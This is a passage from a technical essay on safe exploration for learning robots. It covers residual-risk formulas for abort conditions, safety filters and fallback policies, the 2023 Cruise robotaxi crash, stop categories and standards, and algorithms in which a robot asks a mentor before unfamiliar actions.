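The four requirements lead to a formula for the residual risk of a single action. Let $h$ be the probability that the action is heading for ruin, meaning that it would end in an unrecoverable state if nothing stopped it. The other four probabilities apply only to those cases:

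- $c$ is the probability that a condition covers the hazard.
- $d$ is the probability that the sensors show it, given coverage.
- $t$ is the probability that the robot stops in time, given coverage and detection.
- $f$ is the probability that the robot is safe after stopping, given the other three.

The probability that all four requirements hold is the product $cdtf$. The abort fails in the remaining cases, so

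$$\text{residual risk} = h\,(1 - cdtf).$$

Suppose $h$ is 0.001 and the four probabilities are 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. Their product is about 0.83, so the residual risk is about 0.00017, or one in 5,900. The abort conditions have reduced the risk by a factor of about six. This is the risk of one action, and it adds up if the robot explores every day.

Coverage is the lowest of the four values in this example, so improving it helps most. Raising $c$ from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the residual risk roughly in half, while raising $f$ from 0.99 to 1 reduces it by only about 5%. Detection could easily be below 0.95, since ReAP, one of the learned detectors described earlier, missed about a fifth of failures.

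The operator has to estimate these probabilities from dangerous cases rather than ordinary ones. Suppose the floor is dry 98% of the time, and the robot can always stop on a dry floor but never on a wet one. Wet floors cause slides, so the floor might be wet in half of the cases where the robot is heading for the stairs. In that case $t$ is 0.5, not 0.98, and the residual risk is 0.00058, more than three times the first estimate.

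Suppose the operator has good estimates of $d$, $t$ and $f$ but knows nothing about $c$. The residual risk is about 0.00008 if the conditions cover every hazard and 0.001 (equal to $h$) if they cover none. Without a lower limit on $c$, the formula therefore gives no tighter bound on the risk than $h$.

A very low value of $d$, $t$ or $f$ would be just as bad, but engineers can test these by staging known hazards. For example, they can put a puddle near a marked line and see whether the robot stops before it. Coverage is harder to test because it also depends on hazards that nobody has thought of. To show with 95% confidence that $c$ is at least 0.90, an operator would need a random sample of 29 hazards that result from untried actions, and the conditions would have to cover all 29. The engineers' own list of hazards isn't a random sample, because they wrote the conditions from it. Accident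 records from other robots would be better evidence, provided that those robots did similar work in similar homes.

The operator also needs an upper limit on $h$, which might come from a simulator or from a smoothness assumption that links the new action to familiar ones. With the same abort conditions but no limit on $h$, the formula guarantees only that the residual risk is at most 17%.

The formula leaves out the harm that an unnecessary abort can do. A humanoid that stops in mid-step because of a false alarm may fall, even if the step would have been safe. If $a$ is the probability of a false alarm on a harmless action and $g$ is the probability that the stop then ends in ruin, the additional risk is

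$$(1-h)\,a\,g.$$

If the abort condition gives false alarms on 5% of harmless actions and stopping has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being ruinous, the false alarms add 0.00005 to the risk, nearly a third of the residual risk in the example. If stopping has a 1 in 50 chance of being ruinous, they add about 0.001. The total risk is then higher than $h$, and the robot would be safer without the abort condition.

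### MASE and the perfect emergency stop

It is possible to prove that a robot will stay safe while it explores, if it has a perfect way to stop. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an algorithm called MASE. Each action $a$ in state $s$ has an unknown safety cost between 0 and 1, which must never exceed a limit $b$. From its data, the robot calculates an estimate $\mu(s,a)$ of the cost and an error margin $\Gamma(s,a)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true cost is within this margin of the estimate for every state and action. The robot may take an action only if

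$$\mu(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a) \le b.$$

This resembles the worst-case tests in SafeOpt and SOOPER. If the robot reaches a state where no action passes the test, it performs an emergency stop. It therefore stops before breaking the limit, whereas an earlier method that Wachi and colleagues discuss ends the episode only after a violation.

The robot also has to learn to avoid situations that require a stop. MASE does this by replacing the reward for the last action before the stop with a penalty,

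$$-\frac{k}{\min_a \Gamma(s',a)},$$

where $s'$ is the state in which the robot had to stop and $k$ is a positive constant. The penalty is small when the margins are wide, since the robot may have stopped only because it knew too little. When the margins are narrow, the stop was probably necessary and the penalty is large. As the robot collects more data, the algorithm recalculates the old penalties.

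By the main safety theorem, the robot stays within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$, even during training. In simulated navigation tasks, MASE met its safety constraint in every episode, while all four competing algorithms violated it in at least some episodes. MASE's final policies earned less reward than theirs. Wachi and colleagues think this is because the emergency stops, which are sometimes overcautious, cut exploration short.

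The guarantee depends on an assumption about the emergency stop $\hat a$. If $s_1$ is the starting state,

$$P(s_1 \mid s, \hat a) = 1 \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The stop always takes the robot straight back to the start. This sets both $t$ and $f$ to 1 in the formula for residual risk. It also removes unrecoverable states, as regular resets do in a simulator. Wachi, Shen and Sui acknowledge in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that in many practical applications an agent can't recover by itself after a catastrophic action.

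Wendl and colleagues call the assumption restrictive because it means the robot can in effect "stop time" in any state. A robot sliding towards a staircase can't do that, and neither can one that has just pressed the switch in the gas-filled kitchen.

Wachi and colleagues consider the assumption natural for safety-critical applications, where calling for human help is usually better than breaking a safety limit. They accept that a robot in a hazardous environment should often avoid emergency stops because human intervention is expensive, and suggest that it could learn to return to the start by itself. That would reduce the need for human help, but it doesn't answer the objection that stopping may be impossible. The assumption is nearly true for a slow arm bolted to a bench with a technician beside it, but false for a robot that can't stop instantly or can lose its balance.

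### The Cruise crash

In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise in San Francisco seriously injured a pedestrian by moving again after it had stopped. The car wasn't exploring, but its software had misjudged the situation and so couldn't predict what its next manoeuvre would do. The September 2024 *Consent Order* from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes what happened. A hit-and-run driver struck the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but hit her. It stopped with her underneath, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

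Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved. After a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case it wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. An engineering firm hired by Cruise found that a map error also contributed, because the software didn't recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

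Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, compiled a detailed timeline from investigation reports Cruise had commissioned. The reports are partly redacted, and he advises readers to assume that they show the company in the best possible light. Times are relative to the moment the car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.78 s before | The pedestrian enters the car's lane. Braking at this point would have avoided the collision. |
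| 0.25 s before | The software sends commands to brake and steer. |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). |
| 1.78 s after | The car comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 s after | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). |
| 3.8 s after | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement. |
| 5.8 s after | The software responds to the wheel slip by slowing the car down. |
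| 8.8 s after | The car comes to its final stop. |

The emergency braking provided coverage and detection but failed on timing. The software braked for an object in the road even though it no longer recognised the object as a pedestrian. The car should have stayed where it was after this first stop, but it paused for only a twentieth of a second before pulling over, and this manoeuvre, which was meant to make it safer, caused further injury. Nobody had time to intervene. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

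The software also had trouble detecting the pedestrian after the impact. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

The wheel-slip response, on the other hand, is good evidence for general abort conditions. It reacted to abnormal movement, so the software didn't have to recognise a trapped person. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres). But the response began two seconds after the wheel started to spin, and the car took another three seconds to stop. The investigation described the response as an "immediate stop", although the car was designed to slow down gradually in this mode.

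The car was trying to reach a stable stop, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite its name, this condition doesn't have to be the least risky option. He recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that Cruise may have chosen a quick pullover because the public had criticised its cars for blocking traffic. A car stopped in a traffic lane also creates some risk, so neither waiting there nor pulling over is safe in every case.

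Cruise estimated that its collision software could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving is unlikely to reveal such a rare failure. The company updated the software and said the new version would have kept the car stationary. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise had ceased operations by the time the agency closed its investigation.

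### Slow, weak and small movements

The best case for abort conditions is a robot that moves slowly, can't push hard, and takes small steps. Take the arm that pushed the unfamiliar tin, on a fixed base and still moving at 2 centimetres per second, but with motors that are physically unable to push with more than 5 newtons. After each centimetre, it pauses and compares the scene with an earlier picture. An engineer can then check all four requirements:

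- Coverage: the force limit applies to any damage the arm could do by pressing too hard, whether or not anyone has thought of it.
- Detection: the engineer can pull on the arm by hand to check that its sensors respond, and during each pause the robot can check slower changes, such as a spreading puddle.
- Timing: the fingertip moves only a few millimetres between the trigger and the stop.
- Safe stop: the engineer can cut the power at many points in the movement and check that the arm stays where it is.

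The arm also has very little kinetic energy at this speed. If its moving part has a mass of 2 kilograms, its kinetic energy is 0.0004 joules at 2 centimetres per second, compared with 1 joule at 1 metre per second.

This approach sets a lower limit on $c$ for one large class of harms, those that the arm can cause only by pushing or hitting hard. The engineer needs to know only how much force the most fragile object can withstand, and doesn't have to list every object that might break. Koopman and colleagues similarly suggest that a new vehicle could start by driving at less than 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions, because at that speed it can stop very quickly and is unlikely to kill a pedestrian it hits. Engineers could later allow higher speeds in the conditions where they have shown those speeds to be safe.

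A robot learns less from gentle actions. Pushing a cup slowly shows how much friction there is but not whether the cup will tip over when pushed quickly. Some actions, such as throwing a ball, have no slow version.

Moving gently also doesn't prevent damage if the energy that causes it comes from something other than the robot. A force of 5 newtons can be enough to turn on the gas, press a light switch, or push a glass off a shelf. An operator should therefore turn off the gas, put out any candles, and move fragile objects away from edges before relying on abort conditions. The robot can explore more freely once a light touch can't set off anything dangerous.

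## Providing a fallback that takes over after an abort

An engineer can stop the slow arm on its fixed base by cutting the power, but a humanoid carrying a pan of hot oil needs a *fallback policy*. This is the behaviour that takes over after an abort and is meant to bring the robot to safety.

It is safer to find a fallback that works first, and then allow only exploratory actions that leave it usable. An engineer who designs the exploratory action first may find that no fallback works once it goes wrong. If tests show that the humanoid can reliably put a full pan down on any clear surface within arm's reach, it may try an unfamiliar grip while walking along the counter, but not in the middle of the kitchen, where there is nowhere to put the pan. This doesn't help if the grip fails instantly, but if the pan starts to slip slowly, the robot can put it down.

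### A safety filter, step by step

A *safety filter* applies this rule automatically. It sits between the task policy, which does the work, and the motors. Each time the robot makes a decision, it goes through four steps:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. The filter checks whether the fallback would still succeed from that state.
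4. If it would, the robot carries out the proposed action. If not, the filter replaces the action, often with the first move of the fallback.

The robot near the stair edge needs 0.55 metres to stop from 1 m/s on a dry floor. Its fallback is to brake, and its filter runs ten times a second. When the robot is 0.70 metres from the edge, the task policy's command is to keep going. The filter allows this because the robot could still stop from 0.60 metres. At 0.60 metres, the command is again to keep going, but that would bring the robot to 0.50 metres, too close to stop in time. The filter makes it brake immediately instead, and it stops 5 centimetres before the edge.

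A fixed abort trigger at 0.60 metres would have had the same effect, but the filter also accounts for speed, so a slower robot could explore much closer to the stairs.

The method stays safe over time because the third step concerns the next state rather than the present one. If the fallback works now, and the robot takes only actions after which the fallback will still work, then it will always work, however bad the task policy's proposals are. This holds if the fallback works from the starting state and the predictions are correct.

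### Simulating the fallback or scoring the action

Two main kinds of filter can do the check in step 3. A *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action and then the fallback, up to a time limit. It allows the action only if the simulated robot reaches a state already known to be safe, such as standing still. A *value-based* filter instead uses a learned safety score, usually from a neural network that approximates the value function from reachability analysis.

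Simulating the fallback gives better evidence than a learned score because it produces a complete path to safety, but it needs an accurate model that runs much faster than real time. If the time limit is too short for the fallback to finish, the filter rejects the action, which errs on the side of caution. A learned score is quicker to compute and can work from camera images, but it can wrongly accept or reject an action without warning.

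An early method with a learned score came from Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*. One policy pursues the task reward and another, the recovery policy, reduces risk. A network estimates $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$, the discounted probability of a later safety violation if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The recovery policy takes over whenever

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) > \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}.$$

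*Leave no Trace* trains its return policy to go all the way back to the start, while the recovery policy only has to reach a nearby low-risk state. The network first learns from recorded violations, which people can stage under supervision, so the robot doesn't have to discover every danger itself.

Recovery RL traded off task successes against violations 3 times more efficiently than the next best method on a physical surgical robot that avoided obstacles using camera images, and 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation. This measure of efficiency is useful if a technician can repair the damage, but if a single violation would be a disaster, the operator needs to know the number of violations.

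### Whether a filter gets in the way of learning

A filter that keeps overriding a robot might prevent it from learning its task well. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a good enough filter doesn't. They define a *perfect* filter as one that replaces an action only if the action could take the robot out of the viable set, and always replaces it with one that keeps the robot inside. Their theorem covers a robot that learns with a perfect filter and keeps using it afterwards:

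- The robot never enters a failure state, even during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses.
- Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place.
- If a policy's expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable with the filter, it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any safe policy could achieve.

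The last part follows from a short argument. A safe policy proposes only safe actions, and the filter leaves those alone, so the policy earns the same reward with or without the filter. In the other direction, any policy becomes safe when its actions pass through the filter. The filtered policies and the safe policies therefore produce the same range of behaviour, and the best return is the same for both. If $\phi(\pi)$ is policy $\pi$ with the filter applied,

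$$\max_{\pi} J(\phi(\pi)) = \max_{\pi\ \text{safe}} J(\pi).$$

The theorem rules out failure, but it assumes that a perfect filter exists, that the robot starts in the viable set, and that the physics never changes. To build a perfect filter, an engineer would have to know exactly which actions keep the robot viable, but the robot explores because nobody knows this yet.

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated two-wheeled car in two tasks. In Goal, the car had to reach a target inside a walled square without touching the wall or any of four pillars. In Circle, it had to drive around a circle as fast as possible without crossing the surrounding wall. They compared a rollout-based and a value-based filter with two methods that had no filter. These were constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits expected cost, and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that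 they ran with each episode ending at the first violation.

With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each task, a total of 1.25 million steps. The value-based filter allowed some violations because its learned score had errors, but fewer than either comparison method. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and SAC had the most on Circle. Both filtered versions ended with at least as much reward as the other methods. On Circle, the rollout-based version also learned substantially faster, plausibly because the car spent no time driving into walls.

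These conditions were favourable for a filter, because the car is safe once it has stopped and a filter for a simulated car can test the fallback in advance with the correct physics. The count of violations also excludes any crashes that happened earlier, while the researchers were training the fallback by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, with a real four-legged robot and a human opponent. They played a game in which an attacker tries to get past a defender to a target line. The researchers had trained the robot's fallback in simulation against an opponent that tried to make it fail. In 8 of 10 real trials as attacker and 9 of 10 as defender, the robot did not fall, cause a collision or cross a boundary. It did better than most of the comparison methods, but it failed in 3 of the 20 trials, well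 above the theorem's figure of zero.

Wu and colleagues also added their filter to policies that had trained without one. In simulation, this raised the share of safe games by up to 22 percentage points, but these policies still won far less often than the one that had trained with the filter. They kept selecting unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them. An operator who plans to use a filter should therefore train the robot with it.

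### When every action does some harm

If someone shoves a humanoid hard enough, it may have no safe action left, and an ordinary filter then has nothing to choose from. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, designed a filter that also works in this situation. One network, $Q_h(s,a)$, estimates the worst harm that would follow action $a$ if the robot acted as safely as possible afterwards. A value above zero means a violation. The filter is a second network, which changes the proposed action $a$ into an action $a'$. It learns to minimise

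$$\|a' - a\|^2 + \lambda \max\{0,\; Q_h(s,a') + \delta\},$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ is a large weight. If there are safe actions, the filter picks the one closest to the proposal, because the second term is then zero. If there are none, the second term dominates and the filter picks roughly the action with the least predicted harm. The robot doesn't have to work out which situation it is in.

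Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. The robot had to keep its whole body out of marked regions that represented people, first while walking and then after a push. The researchers compared FAITH with a simpler filter that corrects only the direction and speed of walking. The table gives the simpler filter's results at its safest setting for each task.

| Task | Controller | Runs that stayed out of the region | Average reward |
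|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Walking | Simpler filter | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Walking | FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |
| Push | No filter | 21.53% | 123 |
| Push | Simpler filter | 84.52% | 116 |
| Push | FAITH | 85.45% | 80 |

Each figure comes from 4,096 runs, so 99.95% means two failures. During walking, FAITH was as safe as the simpler filter and earned more reward. After a push, it stayed safe in only 38 more runs, which could be chance. Its reward was lower because it let the robot lose its balance to stay clear of the region. In the runs where every controller failed, FAITH intruded into the region about 7% less on average than the best alternative.

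The researchers then ran the controller on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with boxes in place of a person. After a light push, the robot regained its balance and stayed clear of the boxes. After a hard push, it stopped trying to stay upright and fell away from the boxes. It landed on its legs and torso, protecting its head and hands, where its training had penalised impacts most heavily.

The demonstration is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues report no success rates for the real robot. They also didn't measure how hard the robot would hit someone or count a fall as unsafe, even though a humanoid that falls away from one person could land on a child behind it.

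Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why a fallback should be run during training. While FAITH trains, a backup policy that aims only to reduce harm sometimes takes control, and the system learns from the results. When they replaced these runs with more runs of the ordinary filtered policy, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to an average of 84% in a simple task where a moving point has to brake before a boundary, and from 100% to 98% in a simulated car task.

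Average reward changed little in either task, so an operator who looked only at performance could have missed the problem. Results on the braking task also varied widely between training runs. The published average and spread match those of two perfectly safe runs and one that was safe only about half the time.

### What counts as a safe stop

The fallback has to end somewhere, and the right place depends on the robot's body. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that industrial teams must define a robot's approved exit states in advance. Industrial robot safety uses three stop categories from IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines:

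| Stop category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors goes off immediately. |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off. |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, and the power stays on. |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off.

Cutting the power suits a fixed arm, which typically has brakes that lock its joints when the power goes off. Locked joints are still dangerous if the arm is pressing somebody against a wall, because the person stays trapped.

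It matters where a car in traffic stops. The usual fallback is to pull over, but the Cruise crash showed that this can be worse than staying in place.

A drone falls if it loses power in the air, so after an abort it has to hover or land. Hovering drains the battery and usually depends on a working position estimate, so it can only be temporary. Landing requires clear ground, so an exploring drone should always keep enough charge to reach a known landing place.

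A legged robot also falls if the power goes off. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, use a fallback that brings a humanoid to a stable standing pose, with both feet on the ground and its arms raised. Whether this works depends on what the robot is doing when the stop begins. For a state $x$, they define

$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr(\text{the robot reaches the pose in time and without failure} \mid \text{the stop begins in } x),$$

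where a failure is a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving beyond its limit. A learned monitor estimates this probability as the robot works. If the estimate drops below a threshold $\alpha$, the monitor starts the fallback without waiting for anyone to press a button. The threshold has to leave some margin, because by then the chance of a safe stop is already falling.

To train the monitor, Sun and colleagues ran the fallback in simulation from many moments of a task, concentrating on states where the monitor's predictions were poor. This reduced the number of states that the monitor wrongly classified as safe to stop from, without requiring more simulations. They also ran the monitor on a real humanoid. However, the method covers a known task in a known environment, and an exploratory action could take the robot into states that the simulations never included.

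A humanoid needs power to remain standing, so a stop that leaves it standing fits category 2, which doesn't qualify as an emergency stop. To meet category 1, the robot could first kneel or sit in a position it can hold without power. That takes time and space, and it may be impossible halfway up a flight of stairs.

Safety standards don't yet fully cover mobile robots that balance actively. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the current industrial standards are the 2025 editions of ISO 10218-1 and ISO 10218-2. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively.

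An ISO committee draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028.

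The draft applies only to workplaces that restrict public access, so it excludes household humanoids. It refers readers to ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, for other settings. A revised edition of that standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has reached the final-draft stage.

李 (2026) reports in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* that there is already an international standard for legged robots, but it measures performance, for instance on stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot could do well on such a test even if nobody has checked what happens when it aborts halfway up the stairs.

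### A fallback that nobody has tried

A filter is reliable only if it models the fallback accurately. If the floor near the stairs is wet but the model uses the braking distance for a dry floor, the filter can allow the robot to get too close to the stairs to stop in time.

A learned fallback can also fail on an unfamiliar robot. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trained a shared filter and fallback on four types of two-armed robot and tested them on a fifth, repeating this until each of the five types had been left out of training once. All the tests were in simulation, with an obstacle in the robot's path. On average, the share of runs with a collision fell from 64.1% without the filter to 49.8% with it, but on one robot, the Piper, it rose from 51.6% to 56.0%.

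The calculations were also too slow to control a real arm at the speed of the experiment. The controller made a decision every 40 milliseconds, but the full calculation took about 73. Unlike a simulation, which can be paused until the calculation finishes, a real arm would keep moving.

The first time a robot uses its fallback in a new situation, the fallback is itself an exploratory action, taken when something has already gone wrong. SOOPER's prior policy has the same weakness. Engineers should therefore test a fallback from states where an abort is likely, not just from the easier states where it usually operates. To show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time, they would need 299 independent trials from such states without a failure. Running that many trials is easy in a simulator but laborious on a real humanoid.

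The robot can also rehearse the fallback on the spot. Before it tries a new grip on a pan of hot oil, it can fill the pan with cold water, start from an awkward position, and practise putting the pan down on the same counter. If it spills the water, only the counter gets wet, and the operator learns that the fallback isn't ready.

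## Asking a person before an unfamiliar action

A robot can rehearse with a pan of cold water, but it has no harmless way to practise turning a knob that might release gas. If one of two knobs is dangerous, a robot learning by trial and error has to turn both to find out which. If the robot can instead ask a *mentor*, a person or trusted system that knows what to do, it sees the mentor turn the right knob and never has to touch the other.

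A robot that asks before every action is as safe as its mentor but doesn't save the mentor any work. Plaut and colleagues prove that a robot can ask less and less often and still do nearly as well as its mentor, even if some errors are permanent and nobody resets the environment.

### What the robot sees and how to score it

At each step $t$, the robot observes the state $s_t$ and decides whether to ask the mentor for help. If it asks, the mentor shows the action $\pi^m(s_t)$ they would take in that state. The robot starts with no data and never has to see the same state twice. It learns only from the mentor's answers, because surviving an action doesn't reveal how likely a catastrophe was.

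Its regret compares two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the robot:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s^m_t, \pi^m(s^m_t)\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Here $s^m_t$ is the state the mentor would have reached by step $t$. If the mentor would have walked past the stairs and the robot falls down them, the robot loses reward at every later step. Asymptotic optimality, by contrast, doesn't count the fall against the robot. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the robot is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor.

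### Using an answer in a similar state

To ask less often, the robot has to reuse old answers. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which limits the harm of using an answer in a slightly different state. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$\big|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\|s - s'\|.$$

Suppose the mentor has shown the robot how to lift a 1-kilogram pan, and the next pan weighs 1.1 kilograms. If $L$ is 0.1 per kilogram, lifting the next pan the same way adds at most 0.01 to the risk.

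This is related to the smoothness assumption and has trouble with the same abrupt changes. Plaut and colleagues discuss a spot on an X-ray whose cancer risk jumps at 3 millimetres, and argue that a good description of the situation would not count spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as similar. The robot doesn't need to know $L$ or the whole description, only how far the present state is from earlier ones. But somebody still has to supply a measure of distance that is large wherever the danger changes suddenly, and for an unfamiliar action, perhaps nobody knows where those changes are.

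### The rule for asking

The robot runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts what the mentor would do. At each step:

1. The algorithm suggests an action.
2. The robot looks for the most similar recorded state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, or there is none, the robot asks. It does what the mentor shows it and records the state and the answer.
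4. Otherwise it takes the suggested action.

The robot also asks at a random sample of steps, and uses those answers to improve later suggestions.

The second step looks for the same action, so familiarity with the situation is not enough. A robot may have a long record of the mentor refusing to lift heavy pans, but if the algorithm suggests lifting one, the robot still has to ask because the record contains no example of lifting.

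### Three steps to the guarantee

The proof converts an easy learning problem into a hard one in three stages, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions. The numbers below are for a million steps and a state described by one number, with constant factors left out.

A standard algorithm that is given the right action after every step makes few mistakes over $T$ steps, roughly in proportion to $\log T$. Plaut and colleagues give it the right action at only $k$ random steps. Because those steps are a fair sample, the number of mistakes in the whole run is at most $T/k$ times larger. When $k$ is about 32,000, that factor is about 32.

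The asking rule limits how much each remaining mistake can add to the risk of catastrophe. If the robot takes the wrong action without asking, the mentor must have chosen that action in a state no more than $\varepsilon$ away, so the mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, 32 mistakes add at most about 0.032 in total.

A catastrophe can make the robot lose its reward at every remaining step, a total loss of at most $T$. Over a million steps, an added 0.032 risk of catastrophe can therefore reduce expected reward by up to about 32,000.

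For a state described by $n$ numbers, Plaut and colleagues set $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Multiplying the three factors gives

$$T^{\frac{1}{2n+2}} \cdot T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}} \cdot T = T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

The number of questions grows at the same sublinear rate, so the share of steps at which the robot asks approaches zero as the run gets longer. The total added risk of catastrophe also approaches zero.

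### How many questions that means

The exponent is close to 1 unless $n$ is very small. The table again ignores constants.

| Numbers describing the state | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Bound on added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

With more dimensions, the mentor has more distinct situations to cover. The bound on lost reward equals the number of questions, so for $n = 5$ the robot could lose almost a third of the available reward. At ten decisions a second, a million steps take 28 hours, and even with one dimension the mentor would have to answer a question every three seconds on average.

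Waiting for the rate to fall would also take too long. For the robot to ask at only 1% of steps, it must run for $10^8$ steps if $n = 1$, which is about four months at that speed. If $n = 5$, it must run for $10^{24}$ steps, far longer than the age of the universe. Other factors make this worse. One factor in the regret bound is $d \ln T$, where $d$ measures how complicated the mentor's policy could be. It is already about 14 for $d = 1$ and a million steps.

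Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks. A household robot would then ask only about situations its training data don't cover.

The robot must also know in advance a family of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that without this restriction, any algorithm that asks for help at a shrinking share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This holds even if local generalisation is true and the mentor would never cause a catastrophe.

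### Recognising an unfamiliar state

The theorem assumes that the robot measures similarity perfectly, and an experiment suggests that much depends on this assumption. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises work by Czempin and colleagues on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the wall.

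They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, including disagreement among an ensemble of models, did no better than handing over at random. Two simple rules worked best. Under one, the agent handed over when its preferred action had a low probability, and under the other it did so with a fixed probability at every time step, so it was more likely to get help the longer it took.

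The second rule works only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. A robot that turns the wrong knob may cause harm before it notices that the job is taking too long. The game is very different from a kitchen, but a household robot will meet small changes like a coin in a new place every day.

### Delegating to an advisor

An earlier result by Kosoy needs far fewer questions but makes a stronger assumption about the person. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can hand the choice of action to an advisor and watch the result. The advisor must be "sane", meaning they never enter a trap and have at least some small chance of taking the best action.

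The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the advisor's habits. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor has some chance of taking that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane advisor never takes a ruinous one. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

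Suppose the agent is considering two hypotheses. In the first, the left knob controls the extractor fan and the right knob controls the gas. In the second, the knobs are reversed. Under both hypotheses, the advisor turns only the fan knob. The agent can't tell which knob is safe, so it delegates to the advisor. Once the advisor has turned the left knob, the agent can rule out the second hypothesis and use the left knob without the advisor.

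With a discount factor $\gamma$, the agent effectively looks $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. If that is a million steps, then ignoring constants, its regret is about 32,000 and it delegates to its advisor only about 32 times. The agent can outperform its advisor, because its regret is measured against the best policy and the advisor needs to act optimally only occasionally.

However, the regret bound has large constants, including a factor of $N^{3/2}$ for $N$ hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, this factor alone makes the bound larger than all the reward available in a million steps. The proof also covers only a finite number of states, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many. A robot whose camera never records the same image twice needs something like their measure of similarity.

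The most serious objection is that the person advising the robot would have to understand whatever it has been doing to avoid every catastrophe. People who are careful by themselves may still make dangerous choices if a robot asks for help partway through a plan. For example, someone who would never cause a gas leak while cooking could easily cause one if a robot had taken the boiler apart before asking what to do next.

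She accepts that this is a real problem. She suggests that the advisor keep a diary explaining their reasoning, and that the agent learn to keep one too. A sane advisor wouldn't build a nuclear reactor without first reading an explanation of reactors, so an agent that takes only actions the advisor might take wouldn't either. Critics answer that this amounts to requiring the agent to be transparent, which is itself a hard problem. There is also no proof that the diary would work. It seems more promising for slow, deliberate work such as repairing a boiler than for carrying a pan, where there is no time to read.

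### Calling for help after getting stuck

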